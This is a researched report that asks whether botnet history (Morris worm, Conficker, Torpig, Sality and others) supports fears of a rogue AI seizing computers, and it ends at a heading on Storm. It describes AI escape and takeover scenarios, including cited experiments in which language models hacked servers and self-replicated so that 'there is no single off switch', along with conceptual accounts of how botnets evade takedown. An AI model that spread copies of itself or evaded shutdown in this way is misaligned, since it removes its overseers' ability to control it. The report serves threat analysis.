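# Botnets, Worms and Cryptojacking as Precedents for a Rogue AI Seizing Computers

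## What botnets are and why they are compared with a rogue AI

A botnet is a set of computers or other devices running malware that lets someone other than their owners control them. Each device is called a bot. Its owner often notices nothing, because a laptop still opens documents and a TV box still plays films while it sends junk mail or relays a stranger's web traffic in the background. People have been taking over other people's computers for almost forty years, sometimes millions at once.

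Some researchers who study the dangers of AI see this history as a warning about rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organisation. They suggest such a system could take over computers as criminals have, run copies of itself on them and become very hard to switch off. Whether past botnets support that worry depends on what a bot can do and what an AI model needs from the machine it runs on.

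### How a machine becomes a bot

Much malware still infects computers because somebody opens a malicious file. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks the servers and web domains behind botnets, describes two examples in its half-yearly count, the *Botnet Threat Update* (2026). One is Latrodectus, a Windows program that first arrived in email attachments, then stole data and installed more malware. The other is code on hacked websites that tricks visitors into downloading malware themselves.

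A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, typically through a software flaw that the owner has not fixed. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that a conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks chosen in advance by its designer, so patching the flaws those attacks exploit stops it. But owners patch slowly. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days, through a flaw for which a patch had existed for months. "Worm" refers to how a program spreads and "botnet" to infected machines under someone's command, so a worm can run with nobody in command, and many botnets grow without a worm.

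Other devices are already bots when they are sold. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reported that Google and other investigators held a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, responsible for malware that came with its Android TV boxes. Whittaker (2026), in *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home*, found similar software in off-brand electronics, phone and TV apps, browser extensions and pirated games. The machines recruited this way are cheap, always on, and have very little computing power.

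### How orders reach the bots

A botnet's operator needs a way to reach the infected machines. The simplest is a command server, which the operator uses to send orders to the bots and collect whatever they have stolen. The bots usually make the first contact, because home routers and firewalls tend to block connections from outside. If the police seize the server, the operator loses every bot that depended on it. Spamhaus' *Botnet threat Jan to June 2026* (2026) counted 14,952 command servers in that half-year, down 30% from the half-year before.

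Operators therefore rarely tie their malware to one fixed address. The malware can instead look up a web domain, which the operator can point at a new server whenever the old one disappears. When defenders began blocking known bad domains, operators turned to domain generation algorithms, which *From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots* (Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, 2012) describes. A domain generation algorithm is code that computes a changing list of web domains where bots look for orders. The operator runs the same code with the same starting value, such as today's date, to get the same list, and then registers a few of the names. The bots try the names on the list until one responds. Blocking yesterday's domains doesn't help today, and defenders have to deal with every name on the new list because the operator needs only one that works.

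Anyone who extracts the algorithm from a captured copy of the malware can also compute the list of domain names, and can sometimes register them first. The bots then contact a sinkhole, a machine run by defenders, instead of the operator. This cuts the operator off and shows the defenders which machines are contacting it, but it does not remove the malware. Some operators have tried to prevent this by using starting values that nobody can know in advance. *SoK* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013), a study of botnets without central servers, gives trending topics on Twitter as an example.

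The botnets in that study are peer-to-peer, meaning that the bots pass orders to one another without a central command server. Each bot keeps a short list of known peers and regularly contacts them. Rossow and colleagues model such a botnet as a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of bots and an edge (u, v) in E means that bot v is on bot u's peer list. The operator gives a new order to a few bots, their neighbours pick it up, and it spreads through the graph. Between 60% and 87% of the bots that the researchers enumerated sat behind routers, proxies or firewalls, so they could contact other bots but other bots could not initiate contact with them. The network therefore relied on the remaining bots to keep it connected.

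Removing any one machine from such a graph does little. But the bots cannot reliably distinguish other bots from impostors, because checking identities would require a central authority, which the design avoids. Defenders can therefore join the network, offer false entries for the peer lists and steer the bots towards a sinkhole. Researchers did this to two successive versions of Kelihos, a spam botnet, in September 2011 and March 2012, and a third version was still running when Rossow and colleagues wrote. Some operators built in protections. Nugache, an early peer-to-peer botnet, cryptographically signed some of its messages to keep outsiders from taking control, and the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, which stole banking passwords, automatically blocked sinkholes that communicated too aggressively. Botnets with no central off switch are therefore not new, and how well they withstand determined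 defenders has varied considerably.

### What operators sell

The oldest services sold from botnets are spam and flooding attacks. A flooding attack, or distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, directs traffic from many machines at one target until it can no longer serve its real users. Some services sell these attacks to individual customers, though not all of them rely on bots. *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (Markovic, 2026) reports the seizure of domains linked to one such service, NightmareStresser, whose customers had launched hundreds of thousands of attacks. Botnet operators also steal passwords, use bots to click on advertisements and collect the fees, and charge other criminals for installing their malware.

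Much of the botnet trade has recently moved to proxy traffic. A residential proxy is a home device that relays other people's internet traffic, so that a scraper's or fraudster's traffic looks to a website as if it comes from an ordinary household. Popa, a botnet of TV boxes that Krebs described in *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (2026), appears to exist only for this purpose. Its software registers the device, keeps an encrypted connection open and opens tunnels on demand. Customers mostly use these connections for advertising fraud, account theft and bulk copying of web pages, according to Krebs' later report, *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026). Spamhaus notes that Aisuru, a botnet of household devices that launched traffic floods, has also moved into proxies.

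Few of these uses require much computation. A spam bot supplies an internet address and a little bandwidth, a proxy supplies a home internet address, and password-stealing malware records what the owner types. The exception is cryptojacking, which means mining cryptocurrency on someone else's hardware without permission. Mining keeps the processor busy around the clock, and the operator's earnings depend directly on the speed of the hijacked chips. Of the eight peer-to-peer families whose uses Rossow and colleagues list, seven could launch flooding attacks, four stole credentials and only two mined Bitcoin. Mining is also unusually easy to divide among machines, because each can work through its own guesses and hardly needs to communicate with the others.

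### What running an AI model takes

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers produced by training. Running the model to produce output, called inference, requires keeping the weights in memory the whole time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which language models broke into deliberately vulnerable servers on instruction and set up working copies of a model there. The largest model they copied, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has 122 billion parameters, and its weights take up about 119 gigabytes. It ran on two Nvidia H100s, data-centre AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A smaller model with 27 billion parameters ran on a single 80-gigabyte chip of the previous generation.

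The computer must be able to read the weights quickly as well as store them. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip reads the relevant weights from memory and does arithmetic with them. If a model has 27 gigabytes of weights and uses all of them for every token, writing ten tokens a second requires moving 270 gigabytes a second from memory to the processor. A good graphics card can do that easily, but the main memory of an ordinary desktop PC typically delivers less than 100 gigabytes a second. Some models, such as the 122-billion-parameter Qwen, use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which reduces the arithmetic, but the computer still has to hold all of them.

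Network speed is also a constraint. Sending 119 gigabytes takes more than two and a half hours over a 100-megabit connection, and about thirteen hours over a home line that uploads at 20 megabits a second. Replication is faster between well-connected servers, where Air and colleagues put each one at 30 to 60 minutes, including the break-in. If no single machine has enough memory, several can each hold part of the model, but they must exchange intermediate results for every token, so a slow link between any two of them delays the rest.

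Uptime also matters more for running a model than for sending spam. A spam botnet loses little when someone closes an infected laptop, because another bot can send the remaining messages. When a machine running a model shuts down, its work in progress stops. If that machine held one part of a model split across several machines, the others also stop until something replaces it.

For these reasons, most past bots would have made poor hosts. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable graphics processors, and that the main bottleneck is probably finding ones that are both reachable and exploitable. They expect the pool to grow because capable models are getting smaller and such processors are becoming more common. Their two smallest models are already within the size range of top consumer graphics cards. A network also does not need every machine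 to be powerful. In Guan and colleagues' experimental worm, hijacked machines with graphics processors ran the model, and weaker devices sent it their queries.

### The argument from botnets to rogue AI

The argument goes roughly as follows. People with modest skills have repeatedly taken over huge numbers of machines. They do not even need to write the tools, since botnets come in self-service and ready-to-use form, as the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, noted in *Botnet* (2020). A capable AI would hack at least as well as these people and could attack many targets at once, so it could take at least as many machines. It would then run copies of itself on them, and nobody could find and stop every copy.

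*Memetic Judo #2*, an essay for people who doubt that an AI without a body could do much harm, argues under the heading "Building a Zombie-Botnet" that an AI could hack consumer devices and servers until it commanded "hundreds or thousands of infected computers", some of them running copies of it. The essay warns readers not to assume that an escaped AI is limited to the processing power it started with. Its author admits to lacking the expertise to judge whether large language models could run on networks of small devices, and asks readers for help.

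Air and colleagues emphasize that once an agent has left the infrastructure it started on and begins to replicate, "there is no single off switch", only a growing population of copies in many places. They acknowledge that a rogue frontier system would first have to get its weights out or recreate them, and might need much more hardware than the models in their tests. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told The Guardian, in a remark repeated in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, that the world is "rapidly approaching" the point where no one could shut a rogue AI down. Other experts in the Futurism article doubted that the test results would carry over to real networks.

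The history of botnets is stronger evidence for some steps of this argument than for others. People can indisputably take over many machines, but forty years of spam and flooding attacks provide little evidence that those machines could run an advanced model, because a spam bot never had to hold 119 gigabytes of data. The claim about shutdown depends on how long operators have kept their machines once defenders went after them. An AI might also use a botnet as criminals do, to hide its traffic or earn money to rent computers, which would require no inference on the bots. But the argument as its proponents state it is about hijacked computation, and three questions determine how far any past case supports it.

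The best measure of a botnet's size for this comparison is the number of machines its operator controlled at one time, because copies of an AI that work together have to run at the same time. The total number of machines infected over a year can be far larger than the number available on any given day.

A botnet can survive for years while most of its machines come and go. The peer-to-peer families that Rossow and colleagues studied had lasted from eight months to five years, and the longest-lived was still active when they studied it. A spammer can tolerate this turnover, but an AI would have to send its weights again to every replacement machine that was to run the model.

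The useful computation a botnet supplies is roughly N × s × f. N is the number of machines available at once that have enough memory for the job, and s is their average speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). f is the fraction of that speed left after the owner's own use, the operator's need to stay unnoticed and network delays. A million TV boxes with a few gigabytes of memory each have plenty of memory in total, but N is zero if the job is to run a 119-gigabyte model that has to fit on one machine.

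## How infected machines are counted

Reports on botnets usually give a cumulative count, which is the number of machines or internet addresses observed over days, months or years. They rarely give the concurrent size, which is the number of machines an operator could use at one moment. For the same botnet in the same week, the cumulative count can be thirty times the concurrent size even when both figures are correct.

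Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007), in *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)*, attributed much of the long-standing disagreement among published estimates of botnet size to the lack of an agreed definition. They used "footprint" for the total number of machines infected over time and "live population" for the number in the botnet at one time.

Rajab and colleagues tracked botnets whose operators gave orders in IRC chat channels. The largest had more than 450,000 members when counted by the bots' names and about 100,000 when counted by their addresses. Each botnet normally had a few thousand bots online at a time. One appeared to have 48,500 bots over the whole tracking period but never more than 3,000 at once. The total was so much larger than the number online partly because infected machines came and went quickly, and partly because a chat server could hold only a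 limited number of connections.

### Why addresses mislead

Most bots have no lasting serial number that an outsider can read, so researchers usually count internet (IP) addresses. But an internet provider only lends an address to a customer, and may replace it after a day or a week. The same bot then turns up under a new address and the researchers count it again. A simple approximation gives the size of the error:

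addresses seen ≈ N × (1 + T/L)

Here N is the number of bots connected at any one time, whatever their hardware, T is the length of the count and L is the mean time between changes of address. The 1 stands for the address each bot already has when counting starts, and T/L is the number of new ones it picks up before counting stops. If 100,000 bots get a new address every day on average and somebody counts for 30 days, the total is 100,000 × 31, or 3.1 million. The error depends heavily on the provider and on the length of the count, as the same 100,000 bots show over other periods:

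| Length of count | Addresses seen if they change daily | Addresses seen if they change weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 104,200 | 100,600 |
| 1 day | 200,000 | 114,000 |
| 30 days | 3.1 million | 529,000 |
| 1 year | 36.6 million | 5.3 million |

The approximation assumes, not quite correctly, that the same bots stay connected throughout and that each has its own address. All the machines behind a home or office router share one public address, and some internet providers put many customers on one, so an address count can also be too low.

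Researchers also add errors to the counts. They run captured malware to study it and join peer-to-peer botnets with programs that pose as bots, so they end up counting one another. This was a serious problem with Storm, a spam botnet whose size was disputed. *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem* (Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues, 2008) describes a way to separate Storm's real bots from peers that did not respond, advertised false addresses or were trying to poison the network.

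### The Torpig takeover

The clearest measurement of these errors comes from Torpig, a program that stole banking passwords and card numbers. Its bots found their command server through a domain generation algorithm, but its operators had failed to register all the domains for the coming weeks. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues registered them first, as *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (2009) describes. The bots reported to the researchers' server from 25 January to 4 February 2009. Then the operators regained control by sending out a new version with a different algorithm.

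Each Torpig bot sent an identifier computed from the machine's hard disk, so the identifier stayed the same when the machine's IP address changed. Some machines shared an identifier. In 2,079 cases, reports with the same identifier listed different details, such as the operating system or the version of Torpig. The researchers therefore counted each combination of identifier and details as a separate machine, which gave 182,914. They subtracted 40 that had the standard identifiers of virtual machines, which analysts use to run malware safely, and 74 that sent requests no real Torpig bot would send, leaving 182,800. Over the same ten days, 1,247,642 IP addresses contacted the server, almost seven times the number of machines.

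The address count also grew more steadily than the machine count. New addresses appeared at an average of 4,690 an hour, while more than three quarters of the machines counted had appeared within the first 48 hours. If the researchers had held the botnet for a month, the address count would have kept climbing at about the same rate and the machine count would have risen slowly.

Counting IP addresses also distorted the geography of the infections. Italy had the most addresses, 383,077, and the United States came third with 158,209. But the United States had the most infected machines, 54,627 to Italy's 46,508. Its address count was lower because American providers changed addresses less often. German machines averaged 13.4 addresses each and American ones 2.9. One machine went through 694 addresses in the ten days.

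Even 182,800 is a cumulative count. On average, 48,532 machines were connected at once, with a daily peak at 9 a.m. Pacific time, when people in both the United States and Europe had their computers on. The server therefore logged about 26 addresses over the ten days for every machine connected at a given moment. That ratio is the product of 3.8 different machines for each one connected at a time and 6.8 addresses per machine. The approximation above gives the right total only if L is about ten hours, because a newly arrived machine adds an address just as a provider's change does.

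Counting IP addresses works well over short periods. Torpig's bots reported every 20 minutes, and Stone-Gross and colleagues found that the hourly number of bots was only 1.3% below the hourly number of addresses. Over a full day, the difference was 36.5%. Shared addresses had a limited effect on the count. Although about 79% of the machines sat behind a router, firewall or similar device, the researchers reported only 9,336 bots sharing addresses, about 5% of the botnet. Those bots shared 2,753 addresses, so an address count would understate that group by a factor of more than three.

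Few botnets have an identifier as good as Torpig's. Operators could tell IRC bots to make copies of themselves, each of which joined a channel as if it were another machine. Rajab and colleagues saw this in 20 botnets, which had a combined footprint of about 130,000 bots and produced 2,383,500 copies. Counting names in a channel can therefore be less accurate than counting IP addresses.

### Correcting an address count

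If the identifiers are missing or unreliable, researchers can solve the same approximation for N, the number of machines. Böck, Levin and colleagues (2023) do this separately for each provider's network in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*. If every address in a network lasts for a time d, then A addresses seen over a period T correspond to A × d/(d + T) machines. In the example with 3.1 million addresses, d/(d + T) is 1/31, so the estimate is again 100,000 machines.

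The address duration d varies in real networks. Two thirds of Deutsche Telekom's addresses lasted 24 hours, while Bell Canada's followed no visible schedule. The researchers therefore calculate d/(d + T) for each address duration recorded in a network, average the results, and multiply that average by the number of addresses from the network. They then add up the results for all networks. They got the durations from RIPE Atlas, a system of more than 10,000 small measuring devices hosted by volunteers around the world.

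Those devices have permanent identifiers, so their true number was known and the counting methods could also be tested against it. Over 28 days, a plain count of addresses was 5.12 times the true number, and the corrected count was 0.91 times. An older method, which adds up the largest number of addresses active at once in each network, did slightly better at 0.97. But the devices are almost always on, unlike most bots. To imitate bots that come and go and scans that miss them, the researchers kept each hourly record with a probability of 30%. Over a month, the older method then fell to about half the true number, while the corrected count stayed at 0.89.

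They then applied the correction to early 2018 data on Hajime and Mirai, two botnets of household devices. They estimated that the 33,496 addresses seen over 28 days in the Hajime sample came from 7,269 bots, and the 37,389 in the Mirai sample from 8,654. These estimates cover only a small part of each botnet, because only 1.5% of Hajime's addresses and 3.9% of Mirai's were in networks with enough measuring devices, mostly in Europe and North America. The ratio is more useful. Both samples had more than four addresses per bot, though this could be quite different in Brazil or Iran, where Hajime had many of its bots.

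The method can undercount infections, but this bias suits the question of how many machines an operator can use together. Böck and colleagues point out that it would count seven bots as one if each were active on a different day of the week, in a network where addresses last a day. In that case, an operator would have had only one of the seven at a time.

There is still no general way to count bots that share an address if they carry no identifiers. In the Hajime botnet, at least two bots were active at once behind 9.5% of all addresses. Researchers have also been slow to change their methods. Of 13 earlier papers that counted addresses within fixed periods, seven used 24 hours, although many internet providers change their customers' addresses within that time.

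### Sality, Kelihos and Aisuru

Published figures for a single botnet can differ widely, as they do for Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that dated from 2003. Investigators cut its operator off on 31 August 2026. Two days later, The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reported Europol's figures of more than 11 million addresses linked to Sality to date and up to one million infected machines at its peak. In *Peer Pressure* (2026), CrowdStrike, the security company that carried out the technical work, put the number of infected machines at the end at just over 15,000. An estimate of Sality's computing power based on the 11 million addresses would be more than 700 times as large as one based on the 15,000 machines.

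The largest figure comes from *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026), which reported that Sality had infected more than 11 million devices. The article treated each address as a separate machine, but even rare changes of address add up over 23 years. If each bot got a new address only once a month, 40,000 machines running the whole time would have used about 11 million addresses.

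The peak of one million is more plausible as a number of machines, and an older measurement gives it some support. In February 2011 Sality's bots scanned the entire internet for 12 days, and Dainotti, King and colleagues traced the scan to about 3 million addresses. If addresses changed every one to five days on average, the approximation gives between 230,000 and 880,000 bots at a time. Including bots that took no part in the scan would raise this estimate, while accounting for turnover among the machines would lower it.

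The number of IP addresses seen can diverge from the number of infected machines within days. After defenders took over the second version of Kelihos in March 2012, its bots contacted a sinkhole and sent their identifiers. *Waledac Kelihos Botnet Takeover, Detection and Protection* (Stone-Gross, 2012) reports more than 430,000 addresses and 118,000 identifiers after about a week, with an average of 13,855 bots online and a maximum of 21,215. The address count was by then 31 times the average number online. In the first few hours it had been too low, with fewer addresses than identifiers, because some bots shared an address and providers had not yet had time to assign many new ones.

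Attack data on the Aisuru botnet, which set records for flooding attacks in 2025, has a similar problem. According to Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025), 74% of the addresses that attacked its network were active for two days or less. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, took this as a sign of high turnover. But an address can disappear from the data because the owner cleaned the device, the provider changed the address, or the operator used other bots in the next attack. In the first nine days of October 2025, the share of traffic from addresses that had attacked before rose from 43% to nearly 87%, so at least some devices stayed in the botnet. Cloudflare's estimate of about 500,000 infected hosts is a better guide to Aisuru's size than any running total of addresses.

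Exaggeration adds to the measurement errors in published figures. An ENISA study, reported by eWeek in 2011, found botnet sizes inaccurate partly because there was a strong incentive to exaggerate them. Security companies, for example, get more attention for stopping larger botnets.

A figure can reasonably be treated as a concurrent size only if it counts bots seen within about an hour, or if its source states how many were online together. If a source counts addresses over a longer known period, dividing by 1 + T/L gives a rough estimate, where T is the length of that period and L is how long a machine typically keeps an address. With L set at one day, the estimate would still have been more than twice the actual concurrent size for Torpig and almost four times for Kelihos, because the machines themselves came and went in addition to changing addresses. A total with no stated period indicates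 at most how widely the malware spread, and it cannot be converted into the number of machines the operator held at once.

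## The Morris worm and Conficker

The Morris worm of November 1988 infected a few thousand computers and had almost disappeared within a week. Conficker appeared twenty years later and infected millions of Windows PCs. Its operators soon lost control of most of them, yet close to a million still carried the worm in 2014. How long each infection lasted depended heavily on whether the people responsible for the machines noticed it.

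### The Morris worm

Some of the earliest worms were attempts to share computing power. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) reports that between 1979 and 1981 researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory built programs that moved between machines and did useful work on them. The researchers did not use these programs to break into computers, though some of the worms escaped during tests.

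The 1988 worm, written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, did no useful work. On the evening of 2 November it began to spread through an internet of about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities and government laboratories. It could run only on Sun-3 workstations and VAX computers with the Berkeley version of Unix. It got in through flaws in a mail program and in a program for looking up users, or by guessing passwords. Many machines also let users log in from trusted neighbouring machines without a password, so one infected computer could quickly expose a whole local network.

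The worm contained a check meant to limit the number of copies on each machine. A new copy looked for another one already running, and if it found one, a random draw decided which of the two would quit. But one copy in seven skipped the check and kept running indefinitely. Spafford thought this was probably a precaution against defenders, who could otherwise have run a fake copy that made the real ones quit. A copy that lost the draw also kept running for some time, because it had to work through a long list of password guesses before quitting. And if the exchange between two copies failed, as it easily could on a busy machine, the new copy never checked again.

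Each copy kept looking for machines to infect. When it failed to infect a distant one, it tried its neighbours, which other copies might already have infected. Spafford (1991) reports in *The Internet Worm Incident* that one computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell in a single night. If every attempt had succeeded, the one-in-seven rule alone would have left about 32 permanent copies on that computer.

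Machines soon had little capacity left for anything else. At the University of Utah, the load on the gateway computer, roughly the number of programs waiting for the processor, reached 100 within about an hour of infection. It was normally below 10 at that time of night. Princeton's main computer crashed at a load of 68. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes the faulty check as critical to the worm's failure, because the extra load made people notice the worm and fight back.

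Many of those people were capable programmers. Before 6 a.m. on 3 November, about thirteen hours after the release, a group at Berkeley circulated a first set of countermeasures. By that night the group had posted fixes for both software flaws, and by Friday morning teams at MIT and Berkeley had reconstructed the worm's source code. The worm was gone from most sites by Friday evening, according to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office. Network traffic was close to normal by the following Tuesday, although monitors recorded occasional infection attempts until early December.

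The response could have been faster. Many sites had disconnected themselves or shut down their mail, which protected some machines but also kept out instructions for repairing them. At 3:34 on the first morning, a man whom Morris had telephoned sent an anonymous warning that listed ways to stop the worm, but it took more than a day to reach most of its readers.

The Morris worm could not receive commands, and it was easy to remove from a single machine. It kept its working copy in memory and deleted its files from the disk, so a restart stopped it until another computer reinfected the machine. At MIT's Statistics Center, staff struggled to remove the worm because their computers kept reinfecting one another.

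### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Accounts of the Morris worm often say that it infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. Eichin and Rochlis, of MIT, trace that number to a television interview. On the Thursday evening, two MIT officials told a Boston crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 had caught the worm. The 10% was "a pure guess", but reporters applied it to the whole internet, and some then wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

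GAO found no official count and noted that other sites may not have had the same proportion of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the internet estimated the total at between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford wrote that the worm had affected less than 5% of machines, which also means fewer than 3,000. The popular figure is therefore probably at least twice the true one, and the error came from extrapolating a guess about one university.

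### Conficker and the contest over domains

Conficker appeared on 21 November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched on 23 October. Microsoft had released the patch ahead of its regular monthly date because attackers already had working exploit code. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history written for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

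A second version, B, followed on 29 December. It could also spread on USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords, so installing the patch was no longer enough to keep it out. Conficker switched off Windows updates and common antivirus programs on infected machines and blocked access to security companies' websites.

The bots used a domain generation algorithm to find their operators. Each day they tried 250 new names under eight top-level domains (endings such as .org), or about 91,000 a year.

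In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics, domain name registries and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, began working together in what became the Conficker Working Group. The group registered or blocked each day's names before the operators could use them, and pointed some to sinkholes.

The operators responded with version C. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that the Working Group twice made small errors in March, which let the operators reach part of the botnet and install the new version. According to the Rendon Group, nearly a million machines received the update. From 1 April, those machines computed 50,000 domain names a day.

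The names were also spread over far more top-level domains, more than 116 by The Rendon Group's count. SecurityWeek counted 103 that belonged to individual countries, such as .fr and .in. The registries for these generally had no formal relationship with ICANN, and local laws sometimes made it harder to block a name. The Working Group had less than three weeks to arrange cooperation in more than 100 countries. It still blocked most of the names, and nearly all the members The Rendon Group interviewed considered this part of the work a success.

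But version C no longer depended entirely on domains, because its bots could also pass updates to one another. On 9 April they installed another version, probably through this peer-to-peer channel. The Working Group had cut the operators off from the bots still running versions A and B, which made up most of the botnet, but the operators could reach at least some of the bots running version C.

Blocking domains also did not clean the infected machines. Members of the Working Group called the remaining infections their biggest failure, and thought they should have focused on clean-up sooner and coordinated better with internet providers. Some doubted that a complete clean-up had ever been realistic. The Honeynet Project, a security research group, noted that several organisations had cleaned their machines only to find them infected again after a restart.

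### What the operators did with millions of PCs

The main known use that Conficker's operators made of their botnet was to sell fake antivirus software. The version of Conficker that arrived in April 2009 installed a program that warned computer owners about supposed infections and offered to remove them for $50 to $100. Close to a million people bought the software, though not necessarily all of them through Conficker. Security researchers had feared that the operators would attack the internet's infrastructure, which a botnet of that size could plausibly have damaged.

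Asghari and colleagues think another criminal group probably paid Conficker's operators for each installation, in which case the operators received only part of the proceeds. In 2011 the FBI and police in several other countries arrested members of the ring behind the software, which had taken in $72 million. According to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*, the April version began removing itself on 3 May 2009 but left the peer-to-peer network in place.

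This business needed access to people's screens but made almost no use of their processors. The publicity may also have limited what the operators could safely do with their millions of machines. Microsoft had offered $250,000 for information leading to their arrest, and the fake antivirus campaign made the police pursue them harder.

### Six years of clean-up

Conficker is unusually good evidence of how long infections last, because its operators had largely abandoned it. In most botnets, the number of infected machines depends on both clean-up and the operators' efforts to recruit more machines or recover lost ones. Asghari and colleagues obtained the Working Group's sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014. These covered almost every country and included 223 million different IP addresses in 2009 alone. That total overstates the number of infected machines, because a machine's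 address can change repeatedly over a long period and each new address adds to the count.

To limit that error, the researchers used the average number of addresses seen per hour. Most bots contacted the sinkhole only about once a day, so an hourly count includes only a fraction of them, but if that fraction stays roughly constant, the count shows how fast the total is rising or falling. The researchers also removed sudden drops caused by sinkhole failures and divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers. They analysed 62 countries, leaving out India, where providers commonly put many customers behind one address, and Malaysia, where the data had gaps lasting months.

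For each country they fitted a curve with two parts:

before the peak: bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

after the peak: bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

Here t is time in weeks. In the first part, K is the ceiling that the infection approaches as it runs out of vulnerable machines, r is its growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint of the growth. In the second part, t_P is the date of the peak, H is the number of bots at that date, and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The researchers also tried a standard epidemic model, but it doesn't allow for reinfection, which was a serious problem at some companies. The simpler curve fitted well in every country, with R² between 0.95 and 1.

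The median γ was 0.009 per week. At that rate, infections fall by 37% in a year (1 − e^(−0.009 × 52)) and halve in about 18 months. They fell by about 23% a year in the countries with the slowest decline and by more than half in those with the fastest.

Conficker infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the Working Group began blocking the domains its operators used to control it. The worm could spread without commands, so cutting off its operators did not stop it from infecting more machines. Infections began to fall when no vulnerable machines were left, and no arrest or new patch explains the timing.

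Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of the study. Working backwards from that number at the median rate of decline gives a peak of five to six million. The sinkhole recorded 12 million different addresses in six weeks at the end of 2014, so counting addresses over that period would have overstated the botnet's size about twelvefold.

In about 2015, DomainTools, a company that collects data on internet domains, routinely saw more than 700,000 infected addresses. If the number has kept falling at the median rate since September 2014, only a few thousand infected machines remain in late 2026. At the rate of the slowest countries, about 40,000 remain. These are only extrapolations, and the last machines may well be ones that nobody maintains or replaces.

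### Why national campaigns made no visible difference

Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers. Germany's, which opened in 2010, identified people with infected computers, alerted them through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a call centre. Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had similar programmes, and Finland had run one since 2005.

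Asghari and colleagues expected these countries to have slower growth, lower peaks and especially faster clean-up, but found no clear sign of any of these. A test comparing rates of decline in countries with and without such programmes gave a p-value of 0.54, so a difference at least this large would be quite likely by chance. So few countries ran programmes that the test could have missed a modest benefit, but a large one should have been visible, because most of the decline happened after the programmes had started.

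The centres worked with consumer internet providers, whose networks had between 64% and 89% of the bots in these countries in 2010, so the programmes had not simply targeted the wrong networks. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands told the researchers that providers had received the Conficker data. The providers may have decided that contacting customers about a botnet without an operator was not worth the cost. Two North American providers that did contact customers said some ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected.

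Leaving the machines infected was risky, because the same weaknesses exposed them to other malware. About 15% of the IP addresses seen in GameOver Zeus, a newer botnet that stole banking passwords, also appeared in the Conficker data over the same six weeks. Some of that overlap could have come from addresses that changed or were shared between machines, but it was still 6% when measured day by day. Other criminals could evidently take over some of the machines that Conficker's operators had lost.

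National conditions explained much more than the campaigns did. The researchers divided each country's peak by the share of its computers running Windows XP or Vista, the main vulnerable systems. Countries with high rates of software piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low rates, and countries with poor digital development had about 2.2 times as many infections as those with good digital development. Together the two factors accounted for 78% of the variation. Piracy probably matters because people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, fearing that an update will disable their software.

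In many countries, the number of infected machines also fell more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista. People with Conficker were apparently less likely than average to upgrade or replace their computers. Some of the decline must therefore have come from old PCs going out of use without anyone removing the worm.

### Heavy use and long survival

The Morris worm used so much processor time that people noticed it on the first night. Conficker usually left a PC fast enough to use, and many owners kept using their infected PCs for years. The people running the machines also differed, and a professional administrator in 1988 was far more likely to investigate a problem than a household with an old PC. Running an AI model would burden a computer much more than Conficker did, so Conficker's long survival is weak evidence of how long such a heavy load would go unnoticed.

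Conficker's survival was also of little use to its operators. They could not send orders to most of the machines still infected in 2014, so they controlled far fewer than a million at any one time. An AI that ran independently on each machine would be less vulnerable to this kind of takedown, because its copies could keep running without contacting a command server. Conficker kept spreading for nearly two years after defenders began blocking the domains, which shows the same advantage on a small scale.

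But those machines could not have run a large model. Most were consumer PCs with Windows XP or Vista, and the usual 32-bit version of XP can use at most 4 gigabytes of memory.

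## Spam botnets from Storm to Rustock

From 2007 to 2011, a few botnets of infected Windows PCs sent most of the world's junk email. The operators of Storm, Srizbi and Rustock ran their botnets as businesses, in Rustock's case for years, whereas Conficker's operators lost most of their machines within months. A researcher counted about 200,000 Storm machines online at once in July 2007, and far fewer by October. Press reports that year had suggested that Storm might have 50 million machines and more computing power than any supercomputer.

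### How Storm's bots found their orders

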